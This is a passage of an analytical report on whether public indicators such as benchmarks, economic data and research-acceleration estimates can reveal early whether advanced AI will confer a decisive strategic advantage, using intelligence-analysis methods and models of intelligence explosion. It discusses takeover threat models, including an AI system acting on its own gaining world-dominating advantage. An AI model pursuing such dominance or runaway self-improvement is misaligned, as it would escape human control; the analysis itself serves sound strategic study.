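# Can Observable Indicators Tell Weapon-Like AI from General-Purpose AI in Time?

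## What separates a weapon-like technology from a general-purpose one, and what makes an indicator useful?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could change the balance of power between states in two different ways. In a *weapon-like world*, a lead in AI gives one actor a decisive strategic advantage, a margin of power large enough to override all rivals. In a *general-purpose world*, AI takes effect through slow, broad adoption, as electricity did, and a lead in AI models gives limited power. States plan differently for the two worlds, so they have to judge which one they are in or heading for, largely from what outsiders can see: scores on standard tests (benchmarks), the length of tasks that AI systems complete, economic statistics, chip purchases and company disclosures.

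The *warning gap* is the period when the weapon-like world has arrived or become unavoidable but public evidence does not yet show it. People who expect this gap think the evidence would look much the same in the weapon-like and general-purpose worlds until late. Strategists still disagree widely about what advanced AI will do to world order. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, describe the debates as polarized and try to steer them toward concrete plans.

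### AI as a source of decisive advantage

In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The holder could be a state, a company or an AI system acting on its own. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that whether a technology gives this advantage depends on the holder's situation, since one that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also notes that domination may be much harder than destruction, because the holder may have to be safe from existing and future attacks.

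Several nuclear powers can devastate their rivals, but that ability alone does not give them a decisive advantage. Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on what rivals possess and how well they can defend themselves, so no fixed score on a test of AI capability can mark the point where it becomes decisive.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how AI might confer such an advantage. It argues that comparisons with electricity, software or the printing press miss the dangers to national security, and instead compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technologies. It says AI could produce "superweapons" with two tiers of effect. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue adversaries while nuclear deterrence stays intact, using weapons such as next-generation drones or a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure.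 A "strategic monopoly" would upset the nuclear balance itself, for instance if AI made the oceans transparent enough to reveal missile submarines, located every mobile launcher, or supported a missile shield that stopped any retaliation. Only the strategic monopoly clearly meets Bostrom's definition. These are conjectures, and the paper presents them as such. It adds that some superweapons may not be foreseeable now, which would make it hard to list their warning signs in advance.

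The route to monopoly that they discuss at greatest length is an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers. In their example, one AI does world-class research at 100 times human pace, and its owner makes 10,000 copies. By simple multiplication, that is the labor of a million researchers, but the argument requires a far smaller gain. A tenfold overall speedup would fit a decade of AI development into a year. Even if the process did not explode into superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks), they think it could put the leader far enough ahead to dominate technologically, and that the first mover's advantage might last for years.

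Hendrycks and his co-authors expect rivals to sabotage a project that threatens to deliver the monopoly, so they do not predict that anyone will obtain it. They regard both espionage and sabotage as relatively easy. But rivals can disable a project only if they learn what it is before it nears completion, so a long warning gap would undercut the deterrence they describe.

### AI as a general-purpose technology

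Economists call a technology *general-purpose* if it keeps improving, has uses in most sectors, and needs changes in related technologies to deliver its full benefit. The steam engine, electricity and the computer are the usual examples. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) argue that the effects of such technologies on armed forces are broad, because the technologies enter many military functions at once; partly indirect, because they raise the productivity of the industry that equips the forces; and delayed, because organizations need new skills and structures before they can use them well.

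Their main case is electricity between the mid-1800s and the end of the First World War. Popular and expert observers of the time expected electrical weapons. Publications from 1889 to 1911 imagined engines that delivered shocks on the battlefield, rays of destruction, and ammunition magazines exploded by invisible currents. Armed forces instead obtained searchlights, electric firing of guns, telephones, wireless telegraphy and, on the dreadnought battleships, centralized control of long-range fire. The dynamo dates from 1866, yet American electrification took off only in the 1920s. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board.

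Ding and Dafoe chose the submarine for contrast, as a disruptive weapon from the same period with few other uses. The first modern submarine entered service in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial fleets. Russia kept fairly close to Britain in submarines, which required only a small corps of skilled engineers, but it fell far behind in military electrification, which required companies, technicians and equipment that it lacked. The Russian army's poor communications contributed heavily to its defeat at Tannenberg in 1914.

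Ding and Dafoe expect the military gains from general-purpose technologies to go to armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry, which may reinforce the existing order. They reject the view that these technologies spread quickly and level military power. On this view, power depends more on a wide base of engineers and infrastructure than on star researchers or a few months' lead at the cutting edge.

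If AI follows the same timetable as electricity, the period of gestation that began with the early 2010s breakthroughs in deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) could last until about the 2050s. This estimate is the weakest part of the argument because it rests on a single historical case. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge this limit, and they note that some AI systems differ from electricity in their autonomy. Much of electricity's delay came from people having to learn, reorganize and give up authority. If AI systems could do part of that work themselves, the delay might be shorter.

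The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold a similar view of the economy and society, which they call "AI as normal technology". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that AI's benefits and risks come from its deployment, and they expect gradual impacts even if capabilities advance rapidly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates four stages: methods and capabilities, products, early adoption, and adaptation by organizations and institutions. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes both that diffusion will be slow and that "speed limits" will constrain progress.

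### A range, with movement along it

Few technologies are purely weapon-like or purely general-purpose. Hendrycks and his co-authors themselves expect AI chips to become a currency of economic power, which is a general-purpose effect, and they point out that nuclear physics produced an energy source as well as the bomb. AI could be weapon-like in cyberattack and general-purpose in logistics. It could also begin as one and become the other.

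Members of both camps wrote about that possibility together in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). Three of them also wrote *AI 2027* and expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade. The article's dividing line is "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence), roughly, AI that can do the whole range of human cognitive work. Both camps agree that AI behaves mostly like a normal technology before strong AGI, and that existing benchmarks will probably saturate soon. They write that if strong AGI is developed and deployed within the next decade, the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful. If strong AGI comes more slowly, that view might still hold.

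This agreement matters more for the warning gap than the disagreement around it. If both camps expect AI to look normal up to some point, then the fact that it looks normal now is poor evidence about what happens after that point. Narayanan and Kapoor caution against mixing the two theories, which rest on different accounts of cause and effect, and say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong. But even if we have to choose one theory or the other, the world could still change gradually or only in part.

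The table shows what each world would look like from outside and from within. The predictions follow from the arguments above; the two camps did not write them as a matched set. "Early" means AI is a useful tool, "middle" means it does a large share of the work in AI research, and "late" means its effect on power has become clear.

| Stage | Weapon-like world | General-purpose world | Where they coincide |
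|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Fast capability gains, heavy investment, little effect on national output | Fast capability gains, heavy investment, products that lag behind models, little effect on national output | Almost everywhere |
| Middle | Automated research widens one developer's lead, much of it in unreleased models | Research speeds up, but outside bottlenecks slow the results and rivals stay close | Saturated benchmarks, more AI-written code, more data centers, uneven adoption. They differ in the size and growth of the leader's private advantage |
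| Late | One actor holds a capability that rivals cannot counter; wide economic effects may come afterwards | Productivity rises across sectors; many armed forces improve their communications, intelligence and logistics | In little, though by then the time to respond may have passed |

Most of the dispute is about the middle row. The differences there are real, but they concern unreleased models and research inside companies, which outsiders are least able to observe.

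### What makes an indicator useful

Intelligence services have worked on this kind of problem for decades. The most important quality of an indicator is how well it helps an analyst tell competing hypotheses apart. Richards Heuer calls this *diagnosticity* in Heuer (1999), *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of his articles for analysts at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he compares evidence to a patient's temperature. A fever is a good sign that someone is ill but a poor guide to which illness they have, because many illnesses cause one. Analysts tend to pick a favorite explanation and collect evidence that fits it, overlooking that most of this evidence fits the other explanations too. Heuer recommends a grid with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side. The analyst works along each row, checks how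 well that item fits each hypothesis, and deletes items that fit them all equally, because no amount of such evidence helps to choose between them.

An early attempt to measure this came from the US National Indications Center, whose task was to warn of a Soviet or Chinese attack. The center kept a list of 123 actions that a hostile state might take if it meant to go to war. In *A Study in Indications Methodology*, Ramsey and Boerner sampled 28 of these and asked five experienced analysts to rate each one, from −2 to +2, for its bearing on seven hypotheses that ranged from surprise attack to a diplomatic crisis without military intent. They then compared the hypotheses on eight of the indicators. Surprise attack, pre-emptive attack and escalation each had a distinct pattern of ratings. Limited war and guerrilla war had almost the same pattern, so those eight indicators would have been little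 help in telling them apart. The ratings recorded expert opinion, and nobody checked them against actual wars. Some of the analysts' disagreements also arose because they interpreted the hypotheses differently. Analysts could disagree about "weapon-like" and "general-purpose" AI for the same reason unless they agree on definitions first.

A useful indicator needs *lead time* as well as diagnostic value. Lead time is the interval between the indicator's signal and the moment when it is too late to respond. An AI-enabled attack on a power grid would be strong evidence of a weapon-like world, but it would come too late to serve as a warning. Ramsey and Boerner distinguish tactical warning, which comes from detection devices once an attack is under way and leaves a few hours at most, from strategic warning, which comes earlier and relies on inference about intentions. Strategic warning leaves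 more time to act but is more likely to be wrong.

Analysts must also be able to observe an indicator regularly and by the same standard each time. Pherson Associates' *Indicators* (2012), a training presentation for intelligence analysts, lists observability first among five qualities of a good indicator; the others are validity, reliability, stability and uniqueness. Stability is a particular problem in AI because developers replace models, tests and pricing within months. *Indicators* also tells analysts to discard any indicator that points to several futures, and warns that "Targets learn your indicators and adapt."

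That warning concerns resistance to manipulation. Heuer suggests marking each item in the grid for how easily someone could conceal or fake it, and whether anyone has a motive to. An AI company may exaggerate its models' abilities to attract investors, or understate them to avoid regulation, and a government with a secret lead has reason to let others mistake it for ordinary commercial progress. Some attempts at deception leave traces. The Cold War list included a sudden shift to softer Soviet propaganda during a crisis, which might be an effort to lull the United States.

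Concealment also makes the absence of signs less informative. Before India's 1998 nuclear tests, the US intelligence community had reported no indication that India would test in the near term. Heuer objects that India would have hidden its preparations if it had planned to test, so the absence of signs could not rule out such a plan. He proposes that analysts about to write "there is no evidence that" first ask whether evidence would be visible if the hypothesis were true.

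### The likelihood ratio

Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, turns diagnostic value into a number. The CIA article *Bayes Theorem for Analysis* describes a trial in which analysts judged only the weight of each new item, while a computer carried the running odds forward. The rule for two hypotheses is:

revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

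Here, the *likelihood ratio* is the probability of an observation in the weapon-like world divided by its probability in the general-purpose world. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. People still have to supply the starting odds, and those who start far apart can remain far apart after seeing the same evidence.

Suppose an analyst gives the weapon-like world a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4 (all numbers in this example are invented). The analyst then sees a boom in AI spending, which has a probability of 0.95 in the weapon-like world and 0.85 in the general-purpose world. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.85, or about 1.12, so the odds rise from 0.25 to about 0.28 and the probability rises from 20% to about 22%. Suppose instead the analyst obtains solid proof that one developer's unreleased models are far ahead of every rival's and pulling away. Such proof has a probability of 0.6 in the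 weapon-like world and 0.1 in the general-purpose world. The likelihood ratio is 6, so the odds rise from 0.25 to 1.5 and the probability rises from 20% to 60%.

| Invented observation | Probability if weapon-like | Probability if general-purpose | Likelihood ratio | Revised probability, from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending boom | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.12 | 22% |
| No spending boom | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 8% |
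| Proof of a growing private lead | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6.0 | 60% |
| No such proof | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 10% |

The boom is dramatic but provides almost no evidence, although an analyst could learn a lot from its absence. It would take about sixteen independent observations as weak as the boom to equal the one strong observation, and spending, chip orders and data-center construction are far from independent.

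Secrecy changes the lower half of the table. If a leading developer hides its advantage well enough to cut the chance of proof in the weapon-like world from 0.6 to 0.2, the ratio falls from 6 to 2. Finding proof then raises the probability from 20% to only 33%, and failing to find it lowers the probability only to 18%. The lack of proof, which was mildly reassuring without secrecy, now provides almost no evidence, which is Heuer's point about India.

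The two camps would also use different likelihood ratios in this calculation. Narayanan and Kapoor write that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more skeptical of their view, nor should a disappointing model make anyone more sympathetic to it. In effect, they assign such news a likelihood ratio near 1, because they expect slow impacts at any pace of technical progress. For someone who thinks that automated research leads to a strategic monopoly, a breakthrough in automated research has a ratio well above 1. More data about capabilities cannot settle that disagreement, but data on how quickly capabilities turn into power might.

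### The argument for a warning gap

The argument has six premises and a conclusion.

1. Strategic power can jump while capability rises steadily. Near some level a small gain in capability causes a large change in outcome (a *threshold effect*), and the smooth trend before it gives no sign of the jump.
2. Public tests stop separating the two worlds. Benchmark scores rise in both, as do *time horizons*, the length of task, in human expert time, that an AI agent completes with a stated probability. Both become less informative as models improve.
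3. The decisive developments happen out of sight. Companies use their strongest models internally before release or without it, *AI research acceleration* (the factor by which the use of AI in AI research speeds up AI progress) can widen a lead there, and governments see little of this.
4. Economic and physical evidence does not make up for the loss. Output and productivity statistics register diffusion, which takes time in both worlds. Data centers and chip shipments register investment, which is heavy in both.
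5. Earlier technologies offer no dependable rule for telling early on which kind a new one is.
6. Useful responses take longer to prepare than the lead time that the remaining evidence allows.

Therefore a state that relies on public evidence would probably learn that it was in a weapon-like world too late to respond well.

Premises 2 to 5 together deny that any class of public evidence can distinguish the two worlds early. A single indicator that is early, visible, hard to fake and much more likely in one world than in the other would therefore refute the argument. Premise 1 would fail if power grows roughly in step with capability, because rivals could then watch a lead widen and react as it does. Whether premise 6 holds depends on the response, since a government can order an inspection in days but needs years to build a chip industry.

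Someone can accept every premise of the argument whether they put the probability of a weapon-like world at 5% or 50%. The argument also doesn't justify alarm, because evidence that cannot reveal a weapon-like world cannot confirm one either. A government that treats a spending boom as proof of a rival's bid for dominance makes the mistake that Heuer described.

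## How can steady progress produce a sudden strategic advantage?

The argument for a warning gap starts from the premise that strategic power can jump while AI capability rises steadily. At least three mechanisms could cause this. A long task becomes feasible when the reliability of its steps passes a certain level, a contest can turn a small lead into near-certain victory, and AI systems that do AI research can speed up the development of their successors. With a short calculation for each mechanism, an observer can work out what to measure to see a jump coming.

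### Long chains of steps

Suppose a task has n steps, an AI system gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the whole task. If the mistakes are independent, the system succeeds with probability p^n.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | about 0% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

On a test of 10-step tasks, an AI system's success rate would rise from 90% to 99.9%, which looks like the last small gains on a nearly solved problem. The same improvement would take the system from almost always failing at a 1,000-step task to usually completing it.

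How suddenly an AI becomes able to complete a long task depends on how quickly its errors become rarer. If the error rate per step halves at regular intervals, success on the task climbs from 10% to 90% in about four and a half halvings. A longer task becomes feasible later, but the climb takes the same time. If errors halve every four months, the climb takes a year and a half, and a government that tracks it has some time to react. If they halve every month, it takes less than five months.

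Real tasks rarely fit the formula exactly, because a worker can notice a mistake and go back. If a system gets 99% of steps right but catches and fixes 90% of its errors, it effectively gets 99.9% of steps right, and its chance of completing a 1,000-step task rises from about 0% to 37%. Better checking could therefore produce the jump even if scores on single steps stayed the same. But when people can divide a task into parts and repeat the parts that fail, partial success has some value, and usefulness grows more gradually.

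Some military tasks allow no partial success. Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine AI that locates every mobile missile launcher a rival owns. If the rival has 200 launchers (an invented number), an attacker who finds each with probability 0.99 finds them all only 13% of the time. At 0.999 the figure is 82%, and at 0.9999 it is 98%. The rival can respond by building more launchers. If it has 1,000, an attacker who finds each with probability 0.999 finds them all only 37% of the time. But launchers take years to build, so this response works only if the rival starts before the attacker's reliability has improved.

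### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 and 2023, researchers argued about whether language models themselves improve in jumps. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They plotted scores on tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic against model scale. Many scores stayed near chance over a wide range of scales and then rose steeply, so extending the curve for small models would not have predicted the rise.

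Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring rules had created many of these jumps. If a test gives credit only when every digit of an answer is right, the chance of getting credit follows the p^n formula, where n is the number of digits. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models improved smoothly.

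Later work restored part of the original claim. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even under scoring rules that gave partial credit.

Whether a jump comes from the model or the scoring rule matters less for strategy than for the science of language models. An attacker who misses one launcher out of 200 may face nuclear retaliation, so the outcome itself is all or nothing. Steady progress in the underlying capability can therefore abruptly change what a state can do. The change might still be predictable, since someone who tracks the reliability of single steps could work out when the whole task will become feasible. They would need to know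 what the steps are, how many there are, and how often the system recovers from errors. Outsiders know little of this for an attack on a power grid or a search for submarines.

The choice of scale can also make ordinary progress look explosive. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of a system's mean time between failures, which can rise toward infinity while the same system's share of correct answers approaches 100%.

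### Contests that reward small leads

A lead in capability becomes power only when it changes who wins. Economists who study conflict often use a contest function, which gives the probability that side A beats side B:

probability that A wins = A^m / (A^m + B^m)

Here A and B also stand for the two sides' strengths. A's odds of victory are (A/B)^m, where the exponent m sets how decisive the contest is. A high m magnifies any difference in strength.

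| Leader's advantage in strength | m = 1 | m = 5 | m = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 56% | 73% |
| 20% | 55% | 71% | 97% |
| 100% | 67% | 97% | over 99.9% |

To win 95% of the time, a side needs 19 times its rival's strength if m = 1, but only 1.16 times if m = 20. Luck, terrain, reserves and second chances keep m low. It is high where a single engagement decides the outcome and the slightly faster or more accurate side usually wins.

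No capability test measures m. A test scores one system at a time, so at best it gives values for A and B, and those values depend on the scale used. Ord gives the example of chess, where Elo ratings are logarithms of playing strength, so the same improvement in chess programs looks linear in Elo and exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A different scale for A and B would likewise require a different m. Only the results of contests can determine m, and for advanced AI the relevant contests are military exercises, cyberattacks and wars, which are rare, secret or both.

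The contest function can also express the difference between the two worlds. Suppose a country's strength is the quality of its AI raised to the power s, multiplied by everything else it needs (trained staff, factories, communications) raised to the power 1 − s. If two rivals match in everything else, the ratio of their AI quality affects the outcome with an exponent of m × s, rather than m. With s = 0.05 and m = 20, which makes the contest very decisive, that exponent is 1, and a country with a 20% lead in AI wins only 55% of the time. Ding and Dafoe's history of military electrification describes something like a small s, because the dynamo was of little use to an army without technicians and industry to support it. An AI system that could do the technicians' work itself would raise s.

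Two analysts could therefore agree on every benchmark score and still disagree completely about power, because they assume different values of m and s.

### AI that does AI research

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which AI systems add to the workforce that does AI research, and that workforce builds better AI systems. The loop speeds up or dies away depending on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

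The *returns parameter*, r, measures this. It is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, where "software" means the amount of useful AI work that a fixed stock of chips yields. Each doubling of software then requires 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the previous one. Now suppose AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. Doubling the software also doubles the research workforce, so research goes twice as fast. The time per doubling changes by the ratio of the extra work to the extra speed:

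time for next doubling / time for last doubling = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r = 1.5, each doubling takes 0.79 times as long as the last, and progress accelerates. If r = 0.7, each takes 1.35 times as long, and progress slows. At r = 1, the doublings come at regular intervals. The formula assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much work. If they partly duplicate one another's work, both ratios move closer to 1, but progress still accelerates only when r is above 1.

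Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a year in both cases.

| Months after full automation | Software level if r = 1.5 | Software level if r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 24 | 4.9 | 3.4 |
| 36 | 18 | 5.3 |
| 48 | 187 | 7.6 |

After two years, the paths are only half a doubling apart, which a rough measurement could easily miss. By the end of the third year, the faster path is more than three times as high as the slower one. Before the end of the fifth, its formula gives an infinite value, so the formula must have stopped describing reality by then.

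While people still do part of the research, the two cases are much harder to tell apart. Suppose AI does a share a of the research tasks, and research speed is AI output raised to the power a times human output raised to the power 1 − a (a Cobb-Douglas function). With the number of people and chips fixed, doubling the software multiplies research speed by only 2^a, and the next doubling takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the last. At a = 0.5, each doubling takes longer than the last in both cases, by a factor of 1.12 if r = 1.5 and 1.90 if r = 0.7. The feedback starts to sustain itself only when AI does more than two-thirds of the work if r = 1.5, and never does if r = 0.7.

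In practice, a and the other inputs change too. A company that hands more tasks to AI gets a burst of faster progress whatever the value of r, as long as the AI outperforms the people it replaces. The company also hires staff and buys chips, which hides any increase in doubling time. An outsider who sees progress speed up during the transition learns little about r. The clearest evidence comes near the end of the transition, when the burst either continues or fades.

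Ord goes further and argues that, without strong assumptions about the growth curve, no measurement over a limited period can confirm an explosion or rule one out. Growth can run away to infinity only if the *generation time*, the time to go once around the feedback loop, shrinks toward zero. Ord thinks this very unlikely, because some loops have a minimum duration. Redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, but improving the first and longest stage of training takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. Ord expects a period of rising growth rates, then steady exponential growth at machine speed, and finally a plateau. He proposes that developers report their generation times, which might help outsiders tell how far along this path the developers are.

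### Estimates of the feedback

The available estimates do not establish whether r is above or below 1. The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports estimates by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, based on the history of several kinds of software. Computer chess had the best data and gave r = 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The range within two standard errors, 0.53 to 1.13, includes both fading progress (r below 1) and accelerating progress (r above 1). The DeepMind paper calls the evidence inconclusive and advises developers to prepare for acceleration. Chess programs are also a weak proxy for the systems that companies now build.

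In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) used current data to estimate how close AI is to the same threshold. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Using engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they put the actual figure at about 9% since the launch of coding agents. They stress that this is a back-of-the-envelope calculation and that the figure has been rising. They also allow for a narrow form of acceleration, in which AI gets better at optimizing AI systems without improving as fast at the broader work that has economic value. This would confer much less power.

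Two months later, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation organization METR, drew a more alarming conclusion from METR's estimate that capabilities at the AI company Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backward from that doubling to the *uplift*, or how much faster researchers work with AI than without it:

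1. Capability depends on training compute as well as on better software. If software alone accounts for the doubling, it must be improving about two to three times as fast as before.
2. Better software depends on experiments as well as on labor. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments has not sped up, labor must have sped up by the square of that number, or four to nine times.
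3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after months of it the uplift must be higher still, perhaps ten times.

A tenfold uplift in this sense means each researcher does ten days' work in a day, which is worth more than a team of ten. Anthropic staff informally report about a twelvefold uplift. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, draws a comparison with the Manhattan Project, where physicists who thought twice as fast would not have halved the time to the bomb.

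Cotra extrapolates from this that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project reacted similarly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that Anthropic was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, and all of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

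The extrapolation is only as reliable as its assumptions. METR would not have been surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times, and squaring the speedup in step 2 widens that range to between 1.7 and 9. A large uplift also doesn't show that r is above 1. The faster ideas run out, the more uplift it takes to explain the same pace of progress, so step 3 would give its highest figures when r is low. Cotra's estimate is good evidence that AI already does a great deal of research work, but much weaker evidence that the gains will compound.

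### The bottleneck objection

Skeptics about compounding point out that coding is only part of AI research. Researchers also choose problems, design experiments, wait for results and decide what they mean. If coding took half of their time and AI made it instantaneous, they would finish only twice as much research, because the other half would take as long as before. Cunningham and colleagues list more possible bottlenecks: a lack of research judgment in AI agents, a shortage of good data, and too little computing power for experiments, training or running the agents.

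Bottlenecks can reverse the feedback model's result. Suppose labor and experiments contribute equally to research, as in Cotra's calculation, and the number of chips is fixed. Even if AI does all the labor, doubling software efficiency then multiplies research speed by only 2^0.5, so research accelerates only if r is above 2, rather than above 1. The threshold is probably somewhat lower in practice, because more efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments.

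The reply is based on Anthropic's report that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and coding had taken half of the time, researchers could have used at most twice as much code. The eightfold increase suggests that the proportions are flexible. Under a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights, eight times as much code yields √8, or about 2.8, times as much research, even if AI doesn't help with the rest of the job.

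That reply assumes that a new line of code is as valuable as an old one. If AI systems use 1.8 times as many lines for the same function, the real increase in code is 4.4-fold and the gain in research is 2.1-fold. When code is easier to produce, people also write programs they would not have bothered with before, as one would expect if other work were the bottleneck. The data make a strict bottleneck in work other than coding unlikely, but a serious one is still possible, and the data provide little evidence about experiments. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop further acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

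A strategic advantage may not require compounding. Ord, like Hendrycks and his co-authors, thinks that even a constant tenfold speedup would be dangerous. Consider two developers on the same path, three months apart, whose software doubles in quality every year. The leader's software is 1.19 times as good as the follower's. At ten times the pace, software doubles in quality two and a half times in three months, and the ratio grows to 5.7. If strength in a contest is proportional to software quality, with m = 1, the leader's chance of winning rises from 54% to 85%. With m = 20, the leader's chance is already 97% before any acceleration.

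The calculation assumes that the follower cannot close the gap by copying or stealing the leader's methods, though Hendrycks and his co-authors think doing so is fairly easy. It also leaves out diffusion, so it gives the largest advantage the leader could expect rather than the likely one.

### An abrupt change in mathematics

Mathematics provides a recent example of an abrupt change that everyone could observe. In mid-2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). In August, METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) checked several well-known lists of open problems and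 counted three problems that AI had helped solve that year. It judged that mathematical discovery was probably accelerating but was hard to measure.

On October 6, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's Claude models, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. In early December, djbinder wrote in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months, and called this unprecedented in the history of science.

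The chained-step calculation helps explain this, since a proof is a long argument that a single false step can ruin. But the number of solved problems also reflects how hard companies tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems, so it produced results on roughly 9% of them. The paper estimates that each result took very roughly $100 to $1,000 worth of computing. Some of the jump therefore came from a decision to attempt thousands of problems at once, which nobody outside the company could have inferred from a capability trend.

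A 9% success rate is transformative when failures do little harm and stay private, and a computer can check many of the successes. It would be useless for a disarming strike, where the first failure may bring retaliation. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI research to follow mathematics. He argues from AI's progress in fields where answers are easy to verify that systems as good as the best human AI researchers are at most a couple of years away. Much of AI research has measurable results, which supports the comparison, but many of its experiments need far more computing power and time than an attempted proof.

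The results in mathematics are not, by themselves, evidence of military advantage. In *The Mathocalypse*, an account of the October release, computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the results, though he expects some of the ideas to find uses eventually. OpenAI published its papers, so its rivals could read them the same day. No adversary was trying to prevent the proofs, and no army had to reorganize to benefit from them. The episode shows that AI output in one field can jump within months, but it provides no information about m or s.

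Cybersecurity is closer to military power, and the evidence there is less dramatic. The METR note found that the number of software vulnerabilities known to have been exploited was growing much more slowly than the number of known vulnerabilities. If AI is a general-purpose technology, this pattern would appear because vulnerabilities are discovered faster than they are exploited. The same pattern might appear if AI is weapon-like and a state is saving its best discoveries for later, because the databases record only the attacks that somebody has noticed.

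## What do benchmarks stop showing as models improve?

Test scores are the easiest evidence about AI for outsiders to obtain. The second premise of the argument for a warning gap is that, as models improve, these scores stop distinguishing the weapon-like world from the general-purpose world. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, so it has a maximum score. Researchers call a benchmark *saturated* when models reach that maximum, because its scores can no longer show further improvement.

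### Why a test loses information near its ceiling

The loss begins well before 100%. Researchers often describe test results with an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability and D is the test's difficulty, in the same arbitrary units. A model with C equal to D gets half the answers right. The table applies the curve to an invented test of 200 questions.

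| Capability above the test's difficulty | Expected score | Expected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100 |
| 1 | 73% | 54 |
| 2 | 88% | 24 |
| 3 | 95% | 9 |
| 4 | 98% | 4 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1 |

One more unit of capability removes 46 wrong answers at the top of the table but only two or three at the bottom. Chance alone moves a score of 98% by about two questions, so the model in the last row would tie with or lose to the weaker model above it in about one comparison in five.

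The curve also shrinks the measured gap between competitors as scores approach 100%. A developer two units ahead of its rival leads by 38 points in the middle of the range (88% against 50%) but by only four near the top (99.3% against 95%). A nearly saturated test therefore makes a large lead look small, which matters because before the late stage the two worlds differ mainly in the size and growth of one developer's lead.

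Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that in March 2026, the best models of four companies were within 25 points of one another on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. With a 25-point gap, the higher-rated model wins about 54% of the votes. The models may have become about equally capable, but the scores would also be this close if voters couldn't tell two excellent answers apart.

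### Flawed questions and short lives

Many tests have a ceiling below 100% because some of their official answers are wrong. The journalist Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of subjects from history to genetics. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. A higher score would suggest that its training data included the answer key.

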